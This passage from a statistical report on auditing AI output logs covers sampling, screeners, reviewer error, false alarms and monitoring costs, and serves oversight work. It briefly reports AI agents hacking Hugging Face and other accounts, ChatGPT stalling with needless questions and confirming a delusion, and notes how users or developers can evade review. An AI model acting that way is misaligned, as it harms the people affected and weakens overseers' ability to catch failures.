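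*Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* (Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2019) shows that when a problem grows exponentially, its prevalence at first detection follows an exponential distribution. If inspectors recognise every case, the average prevalence is the daily growth rate divided by the number of samples a day. For a trick whose use grows by 5% a day and a reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day, the average is 0.05/100, or five incidents in 10,000 outputs. There is a 5% chance that the rate will exceed 15 in 10,000 before the reviewer finds one. If the service produces 10,000 outputs a day, an average of 100 incidents will have occurred by the first find. By then about five more will be occurring each day, and that number will be rising.

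A backlog of unread outputs makes this worse. Mastin and colleagues multiply the prevalence at first detection by e^(rλ), where r is the growth rate and λ is the delay before a case becomes detectable. In their example, a rhododendron disease grows by about 0.33% a day, so a 14-day delay raises the prevalence by only 5%. For the trick growing at 5% a day, reading outputs two weeks late would double the prevalence at first detection.

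### A sample as an alarm

Low capture shares matter less if the sample only has to show that a problem exists. If the auditor finds one incident, she can have the company search the whole log for others. She can also trace the incident to its cause, which the developer can then fix for everyone.

In risk-limiting audits, election officials hand-count a sample of ballots to decide whether they need to count more. They stop if the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough, and otherwise draw another sample, potentially continuing to a full hand recount, according to a guide by the Carter Center, an organisation that observes elections. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) defines the "risk limit" as the maximum chance, set in advance, that the audit will fail to detect a wrong outcome.

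Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, describe what they believe were the first four risk-limiting audits. One checked a local measure that had passed by 19.1%. Officials hand-counted 14 of 544 batches, about 3% of the ballots. If the reported outcome had been wrong, the audit would have had at least a 75% chance of leading to a full count. The small sample was enough because officials wanted to know whether the measure had passed, not which ballots the machines had misread, and because a full count would have corrected a wrong result.

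The same approach changes the capture share of a 3% audit of AI outputs dramatically. Suppose one find always leads to a complete search that misses nothing. The audit then captures every incident if the sample contains one, and none if it doesn't, so its average capture share equals its detection probability:

| Incidents in the log | Average capture share, 3% sample only | Average capture share, full search after a find |
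|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 3% | over 99.9% |

A full search takes a lot of reading, however. If the million-output log contains 100 incidents, the auditors will usually end up reading all of it. They save work mainly on logs without the failure, where they stop after 30,000 outputs. If one log in twenty has 100 incidents and the others have none, they read about 76,000 outputs per log on average and still find 95% of all incidents. But if every log has 100, sampling first saves almost no work, and they might as well read everything from the start.

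An audit also needs a rule for what to do when it finds an error. Hall and colleagues criticise election laws that focus on the size of the first sample, because most had no provision for expanding the audit even if it found large errors. In 2008, officials in Boulder County, Colorado, designed an audit to have a high chance of finding at least one error if the outcome of a local race was wrong. They found errors in some contests, but the plan had no rules for what to do next. Alaska's law, by contrast, required expanding the audit to all ballots if the hand count differed from the reported result by 1%.

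A full count after every error would be wasteful, because people and machines will always disagree about some badly marked ballots. Hall and colleagues therefore prefer rules that weigh how much error the sample contains. An AI audit should start a full search after one agent breaks into a computer, but not after one clumsy sentence. *AS 2315* similarly notes that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader consideration of its implications than an error does.

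Searching beyond a known incident can reveal others. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company's review found that an agent had also got into accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

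A search also works only if the records still exist. In Zhang and colleagues' tracing system, each machine briefly keeps a trace of every request in its own memory, and the system collects the relevant traces only after a program detects a symptom such as an error. They compare it to a car's dash-cam that saves the last hour of footage after a jolt. They consider it reasonable to keep traces for only tens of seconds because their triggers are automatic and fast. A human reviewer who waits 100 days on average for a first find needs records kept for much longer. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, only about a quarter of the incidents up to her first find will still be in them.

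Fixing a shared cause prevents future incidents, so it doesn't require old records. Suppose a bug causes one incident a day and would otherwise go unnoticed for a year. If a reviewer reads 1% of outputs and her first find leads to an immediate fix, the average number of incidents falls from 365 to about 97, a drop of almost three quarters. But if the next software update would have removed the bug after 30 days anyway, an average of about 26 of the 30 incidents will happen despite the audit.

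### When an alarm is not enough

Officials can audit an election before they certify the winner, while a mistake can still be corrected. Audits of AI logs usually come too late for that, because the system's replies have already reached users and its agents have already acted. If each incident does irreversible harm, such as deleting files that have no backup, even a full search only shows who was harmed. Finding one incident is still useful for preventing further harm, but with 1% coverage, about 100 incidents will on average have occurred by the time the audit finds its first. The company would have to review 20% of outputs to lower that average to five, and 95% to be 95% sure of catching the very first incident.

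A fix is also less effective when incidents have different causes. Suppose ten unrelated bugs each produce ten of the hundred incidents. A 3% audit has a 26% chance of finding any given bug, so on average it leads to fixes for between two and three of the ten. If every incident has its own cause, the audit leads on average to three fixes and leaves 97 causes in place. The chance of finding at least one incident is 95% in both cases, and also when a single bug causes all hundred, so it doesn't indicate how much a fix will achieve. Searching for outputs that resemble the first find can also miss failures of another kind.

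When there are very few incidents, an audit will probably miss all of them. If the log contains ten, a 3% audit finds none about three times in four. Even if the company sincerely promises to search everything after the first find, that search will then probably never happen.

Under *AS 2315*, financial auditors should handle such cases by examining every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling, and sampling the rest. For example, they would examine any item that could by itself contain more error than they will tolerate in total. An AI company following that rule would read every run in which an agent could do irreversible damage, and sample the others.

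## How clustering, targeting and screening change the odds

So far the auditor has drawn outputs one at a time from the whole log. Many auditors draw whole conversations instead, because a reply often makes little sense without the messages before it. The auditor's chance of finding an incident then depends on how the incidents are distributed among conversations.

### Incidents that come in clusters

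Suppose the million outputs are replies in 50,000 conversations of 20 replies each, and an auditor reads a random 3% of the conversations, or 30,000 replies. If the hundred incidents are in a hundred different conversations, the auditor has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of reading at least one. If they fill just five conversations, perhaps because five users found a trick that works every time, the chance is 14% (1 − 0.97^5).

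With five bad conversations, 86% of audits find no incidents. Most of the rest find 20 at once, so the average share of incidents caught is still 3%.

If the auditor draws 30,000 single replies from the whole log, she keeps the 95% chance however the incidents cluster, provided she can judge each reply on its own. Some failures can't be seen in a single reply. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which OpenAI's ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to go on instead of doing the obvious next step. Any one of those replies would have looked fine. If the auditor has to read the whole conversation around each reply she draws, she will read 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%, of the conversations. She could have had the same 95% chance by drawing 45% of the conversations instead.

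A compromise is to draw some conversations and then a few replies from each, which GAO's manual calls two-stage cluster sampling. If the auditor draws 15,000 conversations and reads two replies in each, she still reads 30,000 replies, but her chance of finding at least one of the five bad conversations rises from 14% to 83%. If she reads one reply from each of 30,000 conversations, it rises to 99%. The method works this well because every reply in those five conversations is an incident. If the incidents are scattered, her chance of finding one returns to 95%.

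Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect. This is the variance of a rate estimated from whole clusters, divided by the variance she would get from the same number of outputs drawn singly. For clusters of equal size it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of outputs in a cluster and ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how alike outputs in the same cluster are. If replies in one conversation are no more alike than replies from different conversations, ρ is 0. If every conversation is either all incidents or all harmless, ρ is 1. For a rare failure, ρ is very nearly the chance that a second reply from the same conversation as an incident is also an incident. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of singly drawn outputs that would be equally informative about the rate.

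For the same hundred incidents and a 3% sample of conversations:

| Incidents in each affected conversation | Affected conversations | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Chance of finding at least one | Coverage needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.21 | 5 | 6,000 | 46% | 14% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 1,500 | 14% | 45% |

For failures this rare, the design effect is the number of incidents in an affected conversation. When that number varies, relying on the design effect can understate the chance of finding an incident. Suppose 80 incidents occur singly and one conversation contains the other 20. The average incident then shares its conversation with 3.8 others, so the design effect is 4.8 and the effective sample is 6,250, which implies a 46% chance of finding an incident. But 81 conversations contain at least one incident,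 so the real chance is 92%. Detection therefore depends on how many conversations the failure affects, and the design effect matters when an auditor estimates the failure rate.

Failures can also cluster in time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that clustered by both user and hour. A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. The routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. The error affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August 2025, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. Poor answers are a milder failure than those this audit is meant to find, but any fault in the systems that serve a model could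 cluster in the same way.

A burst of incidents doesn't hurt an auditor's chance of finding one if she samples across the whole period, but it can if she reads only a single block. Suppose the million outputs are one day's traffic and all hundred incidents occur within one hour. If the auditor picks one hour at random and reads 30,000 of its 42,000 outputs, her chance of finding an incident is only one in 24, or 4%. She can cover every hour by drawing 1,250 outputs from each. This is a form of stratified sampling, in which an auditor divides the log into groups and samples each separately. Bursts may even help her notice a failure sooner, because she would expect three finds within the bad hour, compared with one every eight hours if the incidents were evenly spread.

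### Reading where the incidents are

An auditor who knows where incidents cluster can focus her review on those outputs. Suppose 80% of the incidents lie in a known 5% of the traffic, such as the runs in which an agent has access to passwords. By reading those 50,000 outputs, she captures 80 of the hundred incidents. A random sample of the same size would capture five on average.

Detection also requires reviewing far fewer outputs. The event rate in the risky part is 16 in 10,000, so reviewing about 1,900 outputs from it gives a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. The other 20 incidents are spread over 950,000 outputs, about one in 47,500, and an auditor who reads only the risky part will miss them.

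All of this depends on a signal that separates risky outputs from safe ones. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, compared several such signals. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages of Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. The best signal came from a panel of three stronger models, which scored translations from 0 to 100 without seeing a human translation. In a test set of 3,000 translations, the worst-scoring tenth contained 81.6% of the major errors. Simpler signals did much worse. When Metzger ranked all the translations by how rare and unformulaic the Pali was, the top fifth contained an estimated 49% of major errors. Ranking by unusual length gave 26%, hardly better than the 20% expected from reading a random fifth.

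The 81.6% may overstate the panel's performance, because the same three models also decided which translations contained errors, although they could see a human translation for that task. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked this by personally judging 500 translations, and the panel's scores were still the best signal. But major errors occurred in about 3% of all translations, about 300 times the rate in the running example, so the result is little evidence of how well a panel would detect failures as rare as those in the example. A panel drawn from the translators' own class of models did clearly worse, and Metzger concludes that the judge needs to be stronger than the system it checks, but a developer auditing its strongest model may not have a stronger one.

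The signal in Sheahan's study is far weaker. OpenAI used its reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, and to judge whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

A factor of two helps little when the failure occurs once in ten thousand conversations. Suppose an auditor flags the 5% of conversations in which mood worsens, and the failure is twice as common in those as in the rest. The flagged conversations would contain 9.5% of the failures (0.05 × 2 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95)). The auditor would still have to read about 16,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 30,000 conversations drawn at random. The flagged 5% would contain half of all failures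 if failures were 19 times as common there as in the rest.

The twofold figure covers every kind of violation, from nagging questions to dishonesty, and a particular failure might be more closely related to the user's mood or not related at all. For example, a user may well be delighted when ChatGPT confirms their delusion. AI judges can also read millions of conversations, so a signal that reduces the amount of reading is less useful. Sheahan's method is more useful for discovering failures that nobody thought to look for, because the user's reaction can be evidence of one. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data.

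Targeted reading has another weakness, which GAO points out in audits of government agencies. An employee who works out how the auditors choose documents can arrange the files so that they never choose the fraudulent ones. Similarly, a user who learns which conversations a company reads can keep to the kinds it doesn't read. With a random sample, no user can be sure of avoiding review, because every conversation has some chance of being read.

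### Recovering the overall rate

An auditor who reads mostly risky outputs will find a high share of incidents, and she can't report that share as the rate for the whole log. But if she knows each output's probability π of being drawn, she can correct the estimate by counting each incident she finds as 1/π incidents. If she drew one in twenty outputs from a group, each incident she finds there counts as 20. The sum of these weights estimates the total number of incidents, and dividing it by the number of outputs in the log estimates the rate.

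Metzger's test set needed this correction. It included all 500 translations that a preliminary ranking had marked as riskiest, and 500 from each of five groups of about 9,000 that covered the rest. The panel found 207 major errors in the 3,000 translations, or 6.9%. Of these, 140 were among the 500 ranked riskiest and counted once each. The other 67 came from the larger groups, where about one translation in 18 was sampled, so each counted as about 18 errors. The weighted total was 1,363 errors in 46,479 translations, or 2.9%. The 500 translations ranked riskiest yielded two thirds of the errors found but contained only about a tenth of the estimated total.

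The correction is right on average, but it can be badly wrong in any one audit. Suppose the auditor of the million-output log can read 30,000 outputs. She draws 20,000 from the 50,000 risky ones, so each incident there counts as 2.5, and 10,000 from the other 950,000, where each counts as 95. She will find about 32 incidents in the risky part, which gives a correct estimate of about 80. The other part contains 20 incidents, and she has an 81% chance of finding none of them and a 17% chance of finding one. Her estimate for the whole log will therefore usually be about 80 and sometimes about 175, but rarely close to the true total of 100.

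How she should divide her reading depends on what she wants to know:

| Read in the risky 5% | Read in the rest | Incidents found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 28,500 | 3 | 57 |
| 9,400 | 20,600 | 15.5 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 32 | 45 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 48 | no estimate for the rest |

The top row is equivalent to a plain random sample. To find as many incidents as possible, she should read only outputs from the risky part. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, she should do about two thirds of her reading in the part that looks safe, because most of the uncertainty comes from there.

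The auditor also has to guess which outputs are risky, and a bad guess can make her estimate less precise. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested weighted sampling on six datasets, using scores such as a classifier's own uncertainty to decide which predictions to check. On a small set of breast-cancer records, the scores were a poor guide, and weighted sampling was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, so its average squared error was slightly larger. Also stratifying the records raised the ratio to 1.65. On images of handwritten digits, the combined method was about nine times as efficient as random sampling. But the classifiers' error rates ranged from 0.44% to 19%, and even the lowest is 44 times the rate in the running example.

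When failures are rarer, a single observed failure can dominate the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports this from tests on programming tasks in which a model could fail in several ways. The researchers amplified the failures to have more to study, then weighted the results to estimate the failure rate under the model's normal behaviour. The weighted estimates were far below the rate from direct counting when the amplified sample included few of the programs in which the model normally failed. They were far above it when one of the rare failures appeared once and received a very large weight.

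One safeguard is to reserve part of the review for a random sample of all outputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses this method, known as defensive sampling, to study language models that almost never fail.

If half of the auditor's draws come from the whole log, no incident can count for more than twice what it would in a plain random sample of the same size. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) aims the remaining draws at the kinds of question where it found the models' failures to be concentrated. The auditor finds fewer incidents this way than if every draw were targeted.

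### Screening everything and sampling the rest

A company can run a screener, a cheap automatic check, on every output instead of choosing one part of the log in advance. Reviewers then read everything it flags, including the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest.

Let r be the screener's sensitivity, the chance that it flags an incident, and g the share of unflagged outputs that reviewers read. The screener flags a fraction r of the incidents and passes 1 − r. Reviewers catch a fraction g of those that pass, so the capture share is

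r + (1 − r)g,

assuming that they recognise every incident they read. With r = 0.9 and g = 0.05, this is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Without a screener, reviewers would have to read 90.5% of the log to capture as much.

The screener accounts for nearly all of the capture share. In the million-output log, it flags 90 incidents and misses ten, and reviewers read about 50,000 unflagged outputs to find, on average, half an incident. They would have to read half of the unflagged outputs, chosen at random, to raise the capture share to 95%. Improving the screener's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would achieve the same.

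Adding checks can lower the capture share if each one sees only what the previous one flagged. Lawyers have this problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives the example of a keyword search that finds 70% of the relevant documents, software that recognises 80% of those, and human reviewers who recognise 75% of the relevant documents the software passes on. Together they find 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Grossman and Cormack accuse vendors of quoting only the software's figure. By the same rule, two screeners that each catch 90% of the incidents they see capture 81% when used in sequence. If reviewers instead read whatever either screener flags, the capture share rises to 99%, but only if the two miss incidents independently. Screeners built on similar models may well miss the same ones.

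### Finding out what the screener missed

The formula needs a value for r, which is hard to measure on real traffic. The auditor can count the incidents that the screener flagged, but to find out how many it missed, she has to search the unflagged outputs. A screener that catches nine incidents in ten makes them about a tenth as common there, or about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, she must read about 300,000 unflagged outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. In a log of only a million outputs with ten misses, about 259,000 are enough.

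Reading 5% of the unflagged outputs gives her a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten misses. If she finds none, which is more likely, she estimates the screener's sensitivity at 90 out of 90, or 100%. If she finds one, she counts it as 20 misses and estimates 90 out of 110, or 82%. No result from a 5% sample would give her the true figure of 90%.

If she finds no failures in 5% of the unflagged outputs, she still can't rule out 58 misses at 95% confidence, because the chance of the sample containing none of them is 0.95^58, just over 0.05. The screener could therefore have caught as few as 90 of 148 failures, a sensitivity of 61%.

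Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, analysed the same problem in document searches. In one of his examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000, so it finds 25% of them. An auditor who samples 100 documents from the retrieved pile and 100 from the rest will estimate 31% on average, and about one time in twenty she will find no missed documents and estimate 100%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to draw small samples, which are less likely to turn up something they missed. An AI developer checking its own screener has the same incentive. Publishing the upper bound on misses along with the estimate would remove much of this incentive, because the bound rises as the sample shrinks.

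Lawyers use "elusion" to mean the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), early practitioners developed "an odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin is too coarse for rare failures. In the running example, a sample of 2,399 unflagged outputs would have a 2.4% chance of including a miss, and even if it included none, there could still be up to about 1,250 misses in a million outputs.

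The auditor can improve her odds by using the screener's scores. If most misses scored just below the flagging threshold, she should read more of the outputs in that range. If eight of the ten misses are among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs, reading all of those would raise the capture share to 98%. The other two would occur at a rate of one in 490,000 among the remaining outputs. If she found one of them in a light random sample, its large sampling weight would make her estimate unstable.

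She could also plant known incidents in the log. If the screener flags 90 of 100, its sensitivity to incidents like these is probably between 82% and 95%. This takes far less reading, but it measures performance on failures that somebody thought of, and real ones may be harder to recognise.

Reviewers should not know which outputs the screener has flagged. Grossman and Cormack warn that an estimate may be wrong by any amount when assessors know or can guess how someone has already classified a document. A reviewer who has read a thousand harmless outputs from a pile marked "passed" will expect the next one to be harmless too. Mixing flagged and unflagged outputs in one queue removes that cue.

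The random sample is most useful when the screener misses an entire kind of failure. Suppose an update introduces a new kind that the screener never flags, causing another hundred incidents in the million outputs. For these, r is 0 and the capture share is only 5%. But the 5% sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one, from which the company would learn that its screener needs to look for something new.

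## Reviewer error and the cost of reading everything

The calculations so far mostly assume that a reviewer recognises every incident she reads and never flags a harmless output. Real reviewers, human or automatic, make both kinds of mistake, and every review takes time or money.

### Incidents that a reviewer reads and misses

A reviewer's sensitivity, *s*, is the chance that she recognises an incident when she reads one. An audit with coverage *f* then captures, on average, a share *f* × *s* of the incidents. If a reviewer with 90% sensitivity reads the whole million-output log, she finds on average 90 of its 100 incidents and passes the other 10 as harmless.

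Her chance of finding at least one incident is affected less, because she can make up for low sensitivity by reading more. In the detection formulas, *p* becomes *p* × *s*, where *s* is her sensitivity, so for a 95% chance she must read about 32,800 outputs instead of 29,500. But she can no longer prove that a log is clean, even by reading all of it, because if it contains one incident, she has a 10% chance of missing it.

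Reviewers may catch fewer than 90% of failures. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people supervise the coding tool, which by default used to ask users to approve commands before it ran them. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

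With a sensitivity of 13.6%, a reviewer who read the whole log would find about 14 of the hundred incidents. She would have to read about 217,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she read a million outputs and found nothing, she couldn't rule out 20 incidents at 95% confidence.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval, and its testers were doing a coding task, not looking for failures. A dedicated auditor should do better. But people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage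 screeners. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%. An auditor who reviews outputs for eight hours a day, spending five minutes on each, would come across a one-in-ten-thousand incident about every five months.

These studies are about searching images, and people who read text may be less prone to the effect. If they are prone to it, the effect will be hard to cure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it "particularly stubborn", and *Individual differences* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, of which only one helped. In that one, the experimenters inserted bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

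Like two screeners, two readers who each catch 90% of incidents together catch 99% only if they make their mistakes independently. In Anthropic's test, people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so together they would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. As long as part of the log is unread, an auditor gains more by reading new outputs than by having a second person reread old ones. Two independent readings of half the log would find 49.5% of the incidents, while a single reading of the whole log would find 90%.

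An automatic reviewer's sensitivity depends on how its verdicts are recorded and used, as well as on the model. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automatic checks of an agent that takes food and drink orders with people's reading of every conversation. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the system's pass-or-fail check flagged none. Yet in a set of 220, the language model that graded the conversations noted a suspected bug in 125. It had no category for errors such as a wrong shopping cart, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the pass-or-fail check did not use its grades.

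### False alarms outnumber incidents

The million-output log contains 999,900 harmless outputs. If a reviewer's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs she flags, is 1%, she raises 9,999 false alarms. With 90% sensitivity she also flags 90 incidents, so fewer than 1% of the outputs she flags are incidents.

Epidemiologists call the share of positive results that are real the positive predictive value. In the formula from *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, with *a* for the false-alarm rate, it is

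*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)).

For a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and an event rate of one in ten thousand:

| False-alarm rate | Incidents flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

About half of the flags are real when the false-alarm rate equals *p* × *s*, here 0.009%. Reviewers of AI outputs can have much higher false-alarm rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the company's classifier flagged 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for. That is only about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.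 If one in ten thousand calls were dangerous, then at the measured rates the classifier would flag about 83 dangerous calls and 4,000 harmless ones in a million, so about 2% of its flags would be real.

### Why the flag rate is not the event rate

A company that reports the share of outputs flagged as its failure rate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. In the first row of the table, the reviewer flags 1.009% of outputs, while the true event rate is 0.01%. When the event rate is well below the false-alarm rate, it barely affects the number of flags. This reviewer would still flag 1% of outputs if there were no events, and only 1.018% if events doubled.

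The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two epidemiologists who published it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. The flag rate *q* is made up of true and false flags:

*q* = *s* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or exactly one in ten thousand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade outputs, and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set of outputs whose true labels are known.

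For rare failures, the correction works only if the auditor knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. Suppose the rate is 1% but she believes it is 0.99%. The formula then gives an event rate of 2.1 in ten thousand, twice the truth. If she believes it is 1.01%, the estimate is below zero. She could measure the rate by checking the reviewer's verdicts on 10,000 outputs known to be harmless, but her standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the event rate. Even if she knew the rate exactly, the number of false alarms in a million outputs would vary by about 100 by chance, which is more than the 90 true flags she is trying to detect.

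Estimates below zero occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four estimates of how often language models recommend films outside a catalogue, and three were negative because one of the error rates was estimated from three labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.2% to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, and set the estimate to zero whenever the flag rate was below 3.2%. This avoids negative estimates, but an auditor who did the same would report zero for many logs that contain incidents.

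The correction can also be too imprecise to be useful when the event is fairly common. Edwards and colleagues work through an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive. They estimate the false-alarm rate from a validation study of 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections.

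Low sensitivity can also make the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this happens when the denominator, *s* − *a*, is small. If a reviewer flags 13.6% of incidents and 10% of harmless outputs, the denominator is 0.036, so any error in the flag rate is 28 times larger in the estimate. When a check flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, there are no flags to correct.

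An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties by having someone carefully check every flag. If 90 of the 10,089 flags are incidents, she divides 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 and estimates 100 incidents in the log. The false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate, but she still needs to know the sensitivity. The person who checks the flags must also be reliable, because only one flag in 112 is real and incidents that rare are easy to miss.

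### The price of human review

If a person spends five minutes on each output, reading a million takes about 83,000 hours, or about 42 years at 2,000 working hours a year. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour, each output costs $5 to review and the full million costs $5 million.

A smaller sample is cheaper, but not per incident found. Under random review, each output she reads has a chance of *p* × *s* of being an incident that she recognises, so the average number of reviews per incident found is 1/(*p* × *s*). With one incident in ten thousand and 90% sensitivity, that is about 11,100 reviews at any coverage:

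| Coverage | Cost | Incidents found, on average | Cost per incident found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | 0.09 | $55,600 |
| 3% | $150,000 | 2.7 | $55,600 |
| 100% | $5,000,000 | 90 | $55,600 |

A company that cuts its coverage from 100% to 3% spends 97% less and finds 97% fewer incidents, so each incident costs the same to find. To lower that cost, it has to read where incidents are more common, make each review cheaper, or miss fewer of the incidents it reads. In the risky 5% of traffic from the earlier example, where the rate is 16 in ten thousand, finding one incident takes about 700 reviews. Finding one in the log as a whole would take about 73,500 reviews with testers as inattentive as Anthropic's.

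### The price of model review

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of using one model to monitor another as the tokens the monitor reads times the input price, plus the tokens it writes times the output price.

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, the company's cheapest current model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If the model reads a 5,000-token reply and writes a 200-token verdict, the review costs $0.0005 + $0.0001, or $0.0006. A million such reviews cost $600. OpenAI lists the same prices for its cheapest flagship model, GPT-6 Luna.

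Agent transcripts are more expensive to review because they are longer, and because Haiku costs five times as much per token when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens. The table's figures are based on transcripts of 200,000 tokens, about 150,000 words, with a 1,000-token verdict on each. At an assumed 250 words a minute, a person needs ten hours to read one. The assumed time for a reply is still five minutes, although that is quick for 3,750 words.

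| Reviewer | A million 5,000-token replies | A million 200,000-token transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Person at $60 an hour | $5,000,000 | $600,000,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $24,000 | $820,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $12,000 | $410,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $600 | $102,500 |

Anthropic charges half as much for large batches that can wait, which suits an audit of old logs. Prices have also been falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its previous small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens. That cut lowered the cost of reviewing the million replies with that model from about $6,000 to $1,240.

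A cheap model is worth using only if it detects the failure. An auditor could cut Haiku's price per transcript to about a fifth by splitting the text into pieces of under 100,000 tokens, but the model would then miss failures that show only when one piece is compared with another. Zhang and colleagues found that their system's checks were worst at this kind of problem, for example when a customer's "confirm my order" referred to a proposal several messages earlier.

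The table is also based on the model reading each transcript once, after the run has ended. A company that wants to stop an agent in the middle of a run needs a verdict at every step. If a run has 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each and the model rereads everything so far at each step, it reads about 10 million tokens, fifty times the length of the transcript. Caching lets a model reuse text it has already processed. Sonnet 5.5 charges a twentieth of the normal price for cached text, so the input would cost just under four times as much as a single reading. A monitor can also work from a summary of what has happened. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, about 90% of them input. For 100 steps that is 360,000 to 470,000 tokens, or roughly two readings of the transcript.

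Having people check the flags is often the largest cost. If Haiku had 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag 10,089 of the million replies. At five minutes each, checking them would take 841 hours and cost about $50,000, more than 80 times the cost of the model. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would flag only 190 replies, which would cost $950 to check. Paying for a stronger model can therefore save money overall if it raises fewer false alarms.

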